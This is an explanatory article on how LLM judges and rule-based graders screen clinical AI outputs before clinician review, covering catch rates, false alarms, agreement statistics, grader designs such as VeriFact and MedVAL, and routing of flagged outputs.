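# Automated grading of clinical AI outputs before clinician review

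## How the pipeline works and how its errors are counted

In automated grading of clinical AI outputs, software checks what a clinical AI model has produced before any clinician does. The outputs may be answers to patients, summaries of records, visit notes, messages or proposed orders. The software scores each output, lets through those that look sound and sends the doubtful ones to a clinician. The software is often a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that powers chatbots, and researchers then call it an LLM judge. The safety of this process depends on a few error rates, which published studies name and calculate in conflicting ways.

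### One answer on its way to a patient

A patient who takes a blood thinner and will have a knee operation in two weeks might ask the hospital's online assistant when to stop the tablets. Stopping too late raises the risk of bleeding during surgery, and stopping too early raises the risk of a clot. The AI model that drafts the reply is the generator, and the reply is its output. Suppose the surgical team's instructions say to stop three days before the operation, but the reply says one day.

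A second program, the grader, receives the question and the reply, and perhaps the patient's record or the hospital's guidance, and returns a score for how likely the reply is to be wrong. If the score is above a threshold the hospital set in advance, the grader flags the reply for a clinician to adjudicate, which means approving it unchanged, correcting it or withholding it. If the score is at or below the threshold, the grader passes the reply, and the patient reads it without a clinician having reviewed it.

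The one-day reply can therefore reach her if the grader passes it, or if the grader flags it and a hurried clinician approves it. Either way, it counts as an escaped error. The grader can also flag a correct reply. This mistake is less harmful, but the patient has to wait and a clinician spends time confirming that nothing was wrong.

There is too much material for clinicians to read all of it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at one rural health system. Expert reading is also expensive. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $9.17 per response in a Rwandan study, compared with about $0.12 for the most expensive LLM judge.

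In the same study, the best of the five judges matched clinicians on only four of eleven criteria, which is a reason not to leave the work to the grader alone. More generally, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Authority* that a model able to produce a flawed recommendation may also endorse one.

### Testing before release and live screening

The same machinery serves two purposes, and an escaped error means something different in each.

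In testing before release, a developer or hospital runs the generator on a stored set of questions, with no patient waiting for the answers. The grader marks the answers, and clinicians review the ones it flags. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, an oncologist reviewed the 78 of 1,664 answers that an automated grader had marked wrong. Such tests measure how often the generator errs, or whether a new version is better than the old one. If the grader misses an error, the generator looks safer than it is.

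Counting only flagged errors can also reverse a comparison between two generators. Suppose one makes 40 errors in 1,000 answers and the grader catches 80% of them, while the other makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, of a kind the grader catches only half the time. Clinicians who see only flagged answers will count 32 errors for the first and 25 for the second, so the second will look better despite making more errors. This is a realistic concern with LLM graders, which may score their own outputs too generously. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that such bias could distort comparisons between models even when overall agreement with human judgement seems high.

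In live screening, the grader checks the generator's output before it reaches a real patient or record. If the grader passes the one-day reply, the patient receives that instruction on their phone within seconds. The hospital may never learn of the error unless someone later checks a sample of passed replies.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its risk tiers, which range from the lowest, where errors affect only research, to the highest, where they could harm a patient. Of the 49 studies reviewed, only one had reached production deployment. Nearly all published figures on graders therefore come from testing, and a hospital that relies on them for live screening assumes that they also hold in clinical use.

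### The two-by-two table

Take 1,000 invented replies like the one about the blood thinner. Clinicians read every one of them, including those that the grader passed, and their consensus serves as the reference standard. They find 20 replies wrong and 980 acceptable. Set against the grader's decisions, the counts are these:

| | Clinicians: wrong | Clinicians: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
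| Grader flags | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Grader passes | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from the table.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error prevalence | Share of all outputs that contain a clinically relevant error | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs that the grader flags | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of acceptable outputs that the grader flags | 98 / 980 | 10% |
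| Referral rate | Share of all outputs that go to clinicians | 114 / 1,000 | 11.4% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | Share of flagged outputs that are in fact wrong | 16 / 114 | 14% |

The catch rate measures the grader's safety. Here the grader misses 20% of the errors, or four replies in the thousand, and clinicians can't correct those four because they never see them. If the adjudicating clinician also approves one of the 16 flagged errors, five errors get through in all. The referral rate determines how much clinicians still have to read.

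Prevalence, catch rate and false alarm rate together fix the other two. Write *p* for prevalence, *c* for catch rate and *f* for false alarm rate. Then:

- referral rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*
- share of flags that are real errors = *pc* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The second formula shows why most flags can be false even when the false alarm rate is modest. Acceptable replies outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the grader raises about six false flags for every real one. If 5% of replies were wrong instead of 2%, the same grader's share of real errors among its flags would rise from 14% to 30%.

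Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, shows the same effect with real graders. Ghafouri planted known errors in recordings of AI agents' actions in a simulated health record, then asked six LLM judges to find them. For the strongest judge, 25% of flags would be genuine if 1% of the recordings were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. The share of flags that are genuine therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of recordings that are faulty.

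A low share of correct flags does not show that a grader is unsafe. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, compared how an LLM judge and physicians assessed whether 120 AI answers were more definite than the evidence allowed. The judge flagged 44% of the answers, whereas the physicians' majority found 6.7% unsafe. Only 15% of the judge's flags were correct, but it missed none of the unsafe answers. There were only about eight of those, so its perfect catch rate is a rough estimate. On this evidence, such a grader wastes a good deal of clinicians' time but misses few unsafe answers.

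### Which class is "positive"

Most papers report sensitivity and specificity, terms from diagnostic testing, rather than catch rates. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a test identifies, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone. In diagnosis, "positive" nearly always means that the disease is present, but there is no such convention in grading AI outputs. Some researchers count erroneous outputs as positive and others count correct ones, and switching between these definitions swaps the sensitivity and specificity figures.

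The hypothetical grader catches 80% of errors and accepts 90% of correct replies. If errors count as positive, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%, but the two figures swap if correct replies count as positive. The published "sensitivity" is then the share of correct replies the grader accepts, and the figure that matters for safety, the share of errors it catches, is reported as "specificity".

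The F1 score, a common summary that combines sensitivity with precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right), changes far more. On the same 1,000 replies, the invented grader's F1 is 0.24 when errors are the positive class and 0.95 when correct replies are.

Current studies differ on which result they count as positive. Ghafouri and Afrasyab treat the fault or the unsafe answer as positive. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, treats the correct answer as positive, so its catch rate is its specificity of 90.2% rather than its sensitivity of 94.6%.

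Other papers coin their own terms. *CLExEval* (2026) calls its miss rate the "Hallucination Approval Rate", which is the percentage of known clinical failures that a judge gives a passing score. The safest way to read any of these papers is to ignore the labels, find the number of outputs that clinicians judged wrong, and work out what share of them the grader flagged.

### Why agreement is not catch rate

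Many studies report how well the grader agrees with clinicians rather than its sensitivity or specificity. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found agreement rates between 0.66 and 0.96 in the 13 they compared on that measure. Even high agreement rates can be almost useless for judging how well a grader works as a safety screen.

A grader that catches no errors can have higher percent agreement than one that catches most of them. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a grader that passes every output without reading it agrees with clinicians 98% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. The grader in the table above catches 16 of 20 errors but agrees with clinicians only 89.8% of the time, because its 98 false alarms and 4 missed errors count as disagreements.

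This can happen with real graders, at least on single criteria. When Williams and colleagues asked their judges to rate responses for potential demographic bias, nearly all the judges gave every response a perfect score, but local clinicians disagreed.

Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the formula as κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e), where *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall proportions but assigned verdicts at random. For the grader that passes everything, observed and expected agreement are both 98%, so kappa is zero, which correctly indicates no agreement beyond chance.

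Kappa is less good at distinguishing between graders that flag at least some replies. The table below adds a third, selective grader that flags only 12 replies, all of them wrong. It also includes AC1, an alternative to kappa that the statistician Kilem Gwet devised to stay stable when one class is rare.

| Grader | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
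|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader from the first table | 16 | 98 | 89.8% | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Selective grader | 12 | 0 | 99.2% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The selective grader has a much higher kappa than the grader that catches more errors. A kappa of 0.75 would count as good agreement in most papers, but a grader can reach it while missing 40% of the errors. AC1 is worse for this purpose, because a grader that flags no errors gets 0.98.

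Shankar and Bangdiwala work through a similar case in which two raters each put 5 of 100 items in the rare class but never choose the same item. Agreement is 90%, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. Statisticians regard the low kappa as a paradox to be corrected, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure how often two raters agree. If the rare class is the dangerous one, the low kappa is less misleading than the high AC1.

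The strongest real evidence comes from a German hospital. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges look for errors in letters that explain a tumour board's findings to patients. Median agreement with the experts was high, with an AC1 of about 0.84, but the judges caught anywhere from 13% to 90% of the errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The configuration that caught the most errors had the lowest agreement, an AC1 of 0.517, so anyone choosing a grader by agreement would have rejected it.

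When graders give numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items rather than differences between raters. Genovese and colleagues cite a value of 0.818 for an LLM judge of record summaries, with a median difference of zero from the experts' scores. A judge can achieve both results and still miss every dangerous error.

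Suppose clinicians score 1,000 summaries from 1 to 5, giving 20 dangerous ones a 1 and spreading the other 980 scores evenly from 2 to 5. A grader that matches the clinicians on those 980 but gives every dangerous summary a 5 would still have an intraclass correlation of 0.88 with them and a median difference of zero. Nothing suggests that the judge in the cited study did this, but readers could not have detected it from the coefficient.

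Low agreement can come from false alarms rather than missed errors. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), a human expert rechecked a random subset of an LLM judge's verdicts on answers about electrocardiography and agreed with 80% of them. The expert confirmed every answer the judge had accepted but overruled nearly half of its rejections.

Shankar and Bangdiwala describe a proposal by Cicchetti and Feinstein to report agreement on positive cases separately from agreement on negative ones, like sensitivity and specificity. This suits clinical graders, whose catch rate and false alarm rate should always be reported together because a grader that flags everything catches every error. Ghafouri's judges also flagged too much when they saw only an agent's final answer. They flagged 56% of the faultless recordings, and they flagged faulty recordings no more often than that when the error had left the answer unchanged.

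## How an automated grader is built and what it decides

A grader's error rates depend on what it reads alongside the output and on the kind of verdict it returns. Some graders need the right answer in advance, so they work only in testing before release. Others need only the output and the material it was based on, so a hospital can also run them on live messages and notes.

### A language model with a rubric

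The simplest grader is a general-purpose LLM with written instructions. Its prompt contains the output to be graded, the question or record that output was based on, and a rubric that lists the criteria and the points or categories for each. The model returns a score or category, usually with a short justification. Developers don't have to train a model, and they can change the grader by editing the prompt.

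*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated grader for Stanford's electronic consultations, in which a specialist answers another doctor's question from the patient's chart. An AI model drafted answers to 40 real questions. The grader received each draft with the specialist's actual answer and two worked examples, and decided whether the draft and the answer agreed. The best grading model reached an F1 score of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.75 against the majority vote of three physicians. This design can't screen live drafts because no specialist has answered yet.

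A rubric also leaves graders considerable room for interpretation. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders using the same published rubrics. For the same answers to one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini and physicians each awarded an average of 74% of the available points, while GPT-5 awarded 59% and Claude 57%. None of the models was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave lower scores than the physicians on published case conferences (71% against 88%) but higher scores on emergency cases (82% against 78%). A hospital that sets a score threshold using one model on one task therefore can't assume that the threshold suits another model or task.

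### A judge calibrated to one panel of physicians

Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron, an automated judge designed to match the scores of a particular group of physicians. It is based on Qwen3-32B, an open model that runs on a single large graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data outside. For each rubric, the researchers train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on answers physicians scored. The judge takes the answer and the rubric as input and returns a score with a written justification.

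The training needs few examples. For the diagnostic cases, Buckley and colleagues used 93 scored answers from two cases. Training raised the share of new answers that the judge scored within 10% of the physicians' score from 46% to 61%, while physicians agreed with one another 67% of the time. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead worked less reliably. On consultation notes, five examples in the prompt lowered agreement from 76% to 67%, while training raised it to 81%.

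Balancing the training data is very important for safety, because a judge trained mostly on high scores can learn to give high marks to nearly everything. Good generators earn mostly high scores, so Buckley and colleagues repeated the low-scoring and middling examples, up to five times each, until they balanced the high-scoring ones. Without this step, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, but the share of scores within tolerance hardly changed. A developer who checked only that share would not have noticed that the judge had become worse at recognising poor answers.

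PrecepTron also reproduces the panel's leniency. In one experiment, GPT-5 received only the opening words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and suggested three heart rhythm disorders. She had an abnormal passage between her gullet and the sac around her heart, left by an earlier heart procedure, but PrecepTron gave the answer full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgement and suggest it reflects the original physicians' generous scoring. They measured agreement with those physicians rather than the share of dangerous answers caught, and several of their rubrics require a known diagnosis. The evidence so far supports using PrecepTron to compare generators before release, but not to screen live outputs.

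### Checking a text claim by claim

A discharge summary may contain one false statement among thirty true ones, and a single overall score can easily hide it. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, check each statement separately against the patient's record, in four steps:

1. An LLM splits the summary into short claims, each with one subject and one assertion.
2. The same model splits the patient's earlier notes into facts, which the system stores in a searchable database.
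3. For each claim, the system retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
4. An LLM judge compares the claim with those facts and returns "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", with a reason.

One example is an AI-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found 27 of the summary's 30 claims supported. It rejected the claim that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes showed the tube was for a procedure. It marked another claim, that he had arrived with vomiting, as not addressed.

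On AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 88.8% of short claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Most statements in these summaries were supported, so both figures mainly measure how well it recognises supported statements. Clinicians also found unsupported claims hard to judge. When at least one of three clinicians called a short claim "not supported", agreement among the three was only 34%. Selecting claims this way overrepresents disputes, but 34% is still low. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, which contains 13,070 statements with the clinicians' labels and the verdicts of nine judge models, so other researchers can calculate what share of unsupported statements each model catches.

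VeriFact can't detect omissions, because a missing fact produces no claim to check. It also treats everything in the record as true, including mistakes corrected in a later note. The model can also make mistakes when it splits text into claims. From a sentence that listed several tests and findings, it extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't show. The quality of extraction depends on the model used. In *FactEHR*, a study of 2,168 clinical notes, Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

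A grader that splits a text into claims must combine dozens of verdicts into one decision about the whole text. Wu and colleagues tried such a grader on their 40 consultations, with 80% of claims supported as the cut-off for agreement. It reached an F1 score of only 0.73, against 0.89 for the best prompted judge. Their physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually settled a case, but the grader weighted all claims equally. The drafts averaged about 25 claims, so a draft with one wrong claim about a drug and 24 supported claims would score 96%, well above the cut-off.

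This result counts against percentage totals more than against claim splitting. The sample was small, and the grader compared each draft with a specialist's brief reply, which did not address 49% of the claims. A hospital could instead flag any text with an unsupported claim, but the chance of a false alarm would grow with the number of claims. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and its errors are independent, a text with 30 claims, all true, has a 45% chance of being flagged. A better rule would flag a text only for unsupported claims that could cause harm, such as those about drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up.

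### Fixed rules

Fixed rules can find some errors without a language model. A rule compares a value in the output with a limit or list that clinicians have written. A dose rule might hold the maximum daily amount of each drug, and a unit rule might reject milligrams for a drug that doctors prescribe in micrograms. A rule on required tests might block an order for the diabetes drug metformin if the record contains no recent kidney test. For the blood-thinner reply, a rule would compare the one day stated in the reply with the surgical team's three days.

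A rule gives the same answer every time, and a hospital can state exactly which errors it covers. But it finds nothing outside that list, and it needs a value it can compare. A reply that tells the patient to "skip tomorrow's tablet", for example, contains no number of days to compare. If an LLM has to extract the value from free text, the model's reading errors carry over into the rule's result.

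*Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* (2024) describes a method that combines rules with a language model. Software picks out the medical terms in a claim, and an LLM uses those terms and a description of the database to write a query. For a claim that a patient took a blood thinner last week, the query would search the record for such a drug on those dates. The LLM has no access to the record itself, and a clinician can look through the rows the query returns. The result depends on the query, so searching the wrong table could make a true claim look false.

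### MedVAL: training a validator on injected errors

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) used a method called MedVAL to train LLMs to judge whether a medical text is faithful to its source. The grader, which they call the validator, reads the generator's instruction, the source text and the output. It doesn't need a reference answer or a database search, so it can grade live outputs. It returns a list of errors and a risk level from 1 to 4. The errors fall into eleven categories, including fabricated claims, missing context and overstated urgency.

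Training a grader normally takes many outputs that physicians have labelled. Aali and colleagues avoided this by creating errors of known severity. They had GPT-4o produce a clean version of each text and a second version with deliberate errors, at one of four severities chosen at random. Each severity corresponds to a risk level and an action:

| Injected severity (δ) | Errors requested from the generator | Risk level | Action |
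|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that matter clinically | 1, no risk | Expert review not required |
| 0.33 | Subtle ones, unlikely to influence decisions | 2, low risk | Expert review optional |
| 0.67 | Ones that could plausibly affect decisions | 3, moderate risk | Expert review required |
| 1 | Ones that could lead to unsafe decisions | 4, high risk | Expert rewrite required |

The generator doesn't always follow such instructions, so some examples carry the wrong severity. To filter those out, GPT-4o also graded both versions, and the researchers calculated how well its grades fitted the severity they had requested. Write *a* for its grade of the clean version and *b* for its grade of the damaged one, both on the scale from 0 to 1. The consistency score is:

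*M* = 1 − [*a*² + (*b* − δ)² + (*b* − *a* − δ)²] / 6

The first term penalises a grader for finding fault with the clean version, and the second penalises it for misjudging the damage. The third compares the gap between the two grades with the requested severity. The bracket is at most 6, so *M* always lies between 0 and 1. Aali and colleagues kept examples that scored at least 0.9, a cut-off they chose by judgement.

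Suppose the requested severity is 0.67 and GPT-4o correctly scores the clean version 0. If it scores the damaged version 0.67, *M* is 1. If it scores it 0.33, one level too low, the bracket is 0 + 0.116 + 0.116 = 0.231 and *M* is 0.96, so the example stays. If it misses the damage and scores it 0, the bracket is 0.898 and *M* is 0.85, so the example is removed.

The filter keeps examples where GPT-4o's grade is one level off the requested severity, which can be the difference between "review required" and "review optional". The validator is trained on GPT-4o's grade rather than the requested severity, so it may learn to treat some moderate risks as low ones. GPT-4o's grade may also be the right one, if the generator introduced a less severe error than requested. A more serious weakness is that the filter discards errors that GPT-4o misgrades by more than one level, so the validator never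 sees the examples it would have the most to learn from.

Even so, filtering the 2,000 examples down to 1,131 improved the results. When Aali and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on the filtered set, its four-level F1 score was 42.9%, compared with 33.4% for training on all 2,000. In one of their illustrations, a radiologist's findings ruled out signs of pneumonia, but the AI summary described the findings as "suggestive of pneumonia". A physician and the trained version of GPT-4o both rated the summary high risk. Untrained GPT-4o rated it low risk, which would have let it through.

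### What the MedVAL test showed

Aali and colleagues tested ten models on 840 outputs from six tasks, which ranged from answering questions about medication to translating hospital summaries into Spanish. Twelve physicians graded the outputs without knowing which severity the researchers had requested. They placed 55.6% at levels 1 and 2, which the researchers counted as safe, and the other 44.4% at levels 3 and 4, which they counted as unsafe. Only 90 outputs were graded by more than one physician, so the reference grade for each of the others is one physician's opinion.

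Unsafe outputs are the positive class in the study, so sensitivity should be the share of unsafe outputs that the grader catches. If so, untrained GPT-4o caught 83.5% of them. Training lowered its sensitivity to 79.2% and raised its specificity from 86.1% to 90.6%.

But the accuracy figures in the same results don't fit that reading. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the model classifies correctly, so it should equal 0.444 times the catch rate plus 0.556 times the share of safe outputs it accepts. The last two columns below show the result of this calculation, first with the published labels and then with the labels swapped.

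| Model | Published sensitivity | Published specificity | Published accuracy | Accuracy with published labels | Accuracy with labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 8.6% | 96.0% | 47.4% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 91.9% | 56.0% | 76.0% | 71.9% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 85.8% | 64.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 83.9% | 75.2% | 80.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
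| GPT-4o mini, untrained | 78.4% | 80.7% | 79.4% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained | 84.8% | 83.1% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 83.5% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o, trained | 79.2% | 90.6% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 84.3% |

Swapping the "sensitivity" and "specificity" labels reproduces the published accuracy in every row, within rounding. The study's "sensitivity" is therefore almost certainly the share of safe outputs accepted, and its "specificity" is the catch rate. This reading reverses the finding for GPT-4o. Training raised its catch rate from 86.1% to 90.6% but also raised its false alarm rate from 16.5% to 20.8%.

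The correction matters even more for the small models. Aali and colleagues present Llama-3.2-3B as the largest success because its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe outputs rose from 15.3% to 80.9%. With the labels exchanged, the untrained model flagged nearly every output, safe or not, and the trained one missed 44% of the unsafe outputs. The trained Qwen3-4B, which the researchers released for others to use, missed about 25%. A hospital can count the misses itself, without relying on this arithmetic, by running a validator on the outputs that Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2026) released with the physicians' grades in *MedVAL-Bench*.

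The test also differs from normal use because the researchers requested the four severities equally often, which made nearly half of the outputs unsafe. With that mixture, 78% of the trained GPT-4o's flags would be correct. If only 2% of outputs were unsafe, as in the earlier example of 1,000 replies, 8% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates, and it would refer 22% of all outputs to clinicians.

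Injected errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The physicians counted an average of 3.24 errors in each high-risk output, so a validator had several chances to detect a problem, whereas the blood-thinner reply contains only one error. The error categories reflect problems that physicians commonly see in AI-written text, and Aali and colleagues support this by citing a taxonomy from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The kinds of error are therefore realistic, but their number and frequency may not be.

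All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the catch rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The method, the risk levels and the physicians' grades remain useful for testing newer models.

### From verdict to route

The hospital has to decide where outputs at each risk level go. MedVAL's four actions cover much of this, with levels 3 and 4 going to a clinician and level 1 passing. Level 2 is less clear because software can't carry out "review optional", which in live screening will often mean no review. Flagging level 2 as well would have raised the share of outputs counted as unsafe or doubtful in the MedVAL test from 44.4% to 63.3%, so this choice has a large effect on clinicians' workload.

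Severity alone is not enough, because the grader may assign the wrong level. A safer router applies its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that sends the output to a clinician:

1. **Category.** Does the output belong to a type that always goes to a clinician?
2. **Hard rules.** Does it break a rule on doses, units or required tests?
3. **Severity.** Does the grader place it at level 3 or 4?
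4. **Confidence.** Is the grader unsure of a lower level?

The rules come before the grader's verdict so that a fluent, plausible text can't talk its way past a dose limit. Confidence comes last because it matters only for outputs that would otherwise pass. These invented examples show the order at work:

| Output | What the router finds | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a patient who mentions suicidal thoughts | Category that always goes to a clinician | Flag |
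| Blood-thinner reply that says one day | Breaks the three-day rule | Flag |
| Visit note that names the wrong wrist | No rule broken, level 4 | Flag for rewriting |
| Scan summary that leaves out the word "mild" | Level 2 on one run, level 3 on the next | Flag |
| Reply about where to park | Level 1 on every run | Pass |

MedVAL returns a level rather than a probability, so the hospital has to estimate confidence another way. It can run the grader several times, or run two different graders, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Averaging the scores would hide that disagreement, since two favourable scores can outweigh the one that reflects the error. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that can't recognise an error will miss it on every run. If a grader returns a continuous score, the hospital must also choose a threshold, and it needs its own labelled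 cases to do so.

Sending whole categories of output straight to clinicians protects against errors that the grader can't detect, but how much it helps depends on how many of the errors fall in those categories. The grader in the first table catches 80% of errors and refers 11.4% of outputs. Suppose the hospital also sends a tenth of all outputs, chosen by category, straight to clinicians. If errors are no more common in those categories than elsewhere, the referral rate rises to 20.3% and the catch rate only to 82%. If half of all errors fall in those categories, the catch rate rises to 90% for about the same referral rate. Hospitals should therefore choose the categories from their own error records, and add any in which a single mistake could kill a patient.

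A flagged output can be regenerated instead of going straight to a clinician. MedVAL's instructions to its physicians allow this for high-risk outputs, and Chung and colleagues suggest that software could use VeriFact's scores to reject and revise a text before a clinician sees it. This saves work if the new version is correct. But if the generator keeps making the same mistake, each retry is another chance for the grader to miss it. If a grader catches 80% of errors and its misses are independent, the chance that it passes an incorrect version is 20% on the first attempt and rises to 49% with two retries. A router that allows retries should therefore limit them, and send any output that has failed once to a clinician even if the next version passes.

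## Which errors graders catch and which they miss

Published catch rates for clinical graders range from almost zero to 100%. The choice of model explains some of that range, but much of it depends on the kind of error and on what the grader can read besides the output.

### A strong result on real patients' questions

The most encouraging figures come from the Mayo Clinic, where surgical patients asked an AI assistant questions. Collaco and colleagues collected 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients at two sites between March and August 2026. Two physicians independently classified each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician when necessary, and their consensus served as the reference standard. The grader then judged the same exchanges using the guidance the assistant had retrieved and a separate library of approved clinical content.

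| | Physicians: incorrect | Physicians: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| Grader passes | 35 | 878 | 913 |
| Total | 357 | 928 | 1,285 |

The catch rate was 90.2% and the false alarm rate 5.4%. About 87% of the flags marked real errors, largely because the assistant's error rate was high, at 28%.

"Incorrect" here covers wrong and incomplete answers, needless advice to call emergency services, and replies to questions outside the assistant's remit, such as insurance. Of the 35 incorrect answers that the grader passed, 23 were replies to clinical questions, which it graded as correct. In seven more, it misclassified a proper clinical question as out of scope and approved the assistant's handling of it. In the other five, the assistant had answered a question it should have declined. These counts don't show how many of the 35 answers could have harmed a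 patient.

Most of the 50 false alarms came from strict grading. In half of the 50, the grader objected that the answer was incomplete or too vague about what the patient had asked, such as the timing of a step. In another ten, it objected to generic emergency advice. A different panel of physicians might have agreed with the grader on some of these.

The grader ran only retrospectively, so its verdicts did not affect what patients read. It used the same base model as the assistant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two may make the same mistakes. The study's confidence interval of 87% to 93% assumes that all exchanges are independent, but patients asked about 11 questions each on average, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

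For testing before release, the result is even better than the catch rate suggests, because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The grader judged 71.1% of the answers correct and the physicians 72.2%, so a developer would have had a nearly accurate estimate of how often the assistant was correct. In live screening, the errors would not have offset each other, because 35 incorrect answers would have gone out and clinicians would have spent time on 50 acceptable ones.

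### The same task with other models and prompts

A hospital can't assume that another grader would do as well. Pakull and colleagues, at the university hospital in Essen, tested six open models that a hospital can run on its own computers by having them look for errors in 710 sections of letters to cancer patients. Two oncologists had read every section, and a section counted as faulty if either found a major or critical error.

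When the prompt included the rules used to train the human raters, the large Qwen3-235B model caught 90% of the faulty sections, the highest rate, and MedGemma, a smaller Google model trained on medical material, caught 13%, the lowest. Adding the rules raised the catch rates of four models by 7.5 to 10.2 points but lowered MedGemma's by 9.8. Worked examples in the prompt also had mixed effects, raising one model's catch rate by 16.7 points and lowering another's by 14.8. A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before it answers caught only 62% of the faulty sections, although its flags were more often right.

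The configuration that caught 90% of errors agreed least with the oncologists because it raised many false alarms. Its 10% miss rate has a confidence interval of 5% to 18%.

Afrasyab found a similar trade-off when a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded overconfident answers. The first 120 answers included very few unsafe ones, so Afrasyab assembled another 72 from cases and prompts likely to produce unsafe answers, without looking at the grader's verdicts. Physicians could judge 66 of these, and a majority of the physicians rated six unsafe. The grader caught all six but also flagged 27 of the 60 acceptable answers, a specificity of 0.55. With only six unsafe answers, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 61% to 100%, so this grader may be no better than the Mayo one at catching errors, and it raises far more false alarms.

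A grader can also give different verdicts on the same output, so whether a clinician sees that output sometimes depends on chance. In the Essen study, repeated runs of the same grader on the same section disagreed 6.5% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model.

### Changed facts and missing facts

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. If a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and the scribe leaves it out, every sentence in the note may still be true.

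Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how often graders notice such gaps. They started with consultation transcripts and the notes clinicians had written from them. All 98 notes they checked differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered, averaging seven such differences per note in one collection and nearly eleven in the other. The researchers therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

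They then tried eight versions of a grader, which differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the grader gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether it answered once or eight times. A grader that detects the damage should score a damaged note below the intact one. Random guessing would rank the pair correctly 50% of the time. Counting ties as half, the eight versions did so 79% to 94% of the time when facts were added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when facts were missing.

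In live use, a grader has no complete version of the note to compare with. When grading single notes, the best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that chance could explain. The yes-or-no versions that looked for missing information flagged about 40% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues also tested the grader they use in production, whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Telling it to report omissions raised its catch rate from 16% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%. Rewriting prompts automatically produced no gain that held up on new notes. They attribute the missed omissions to the grader having no words in the note to compare with the transcript, as it would with an added statement.

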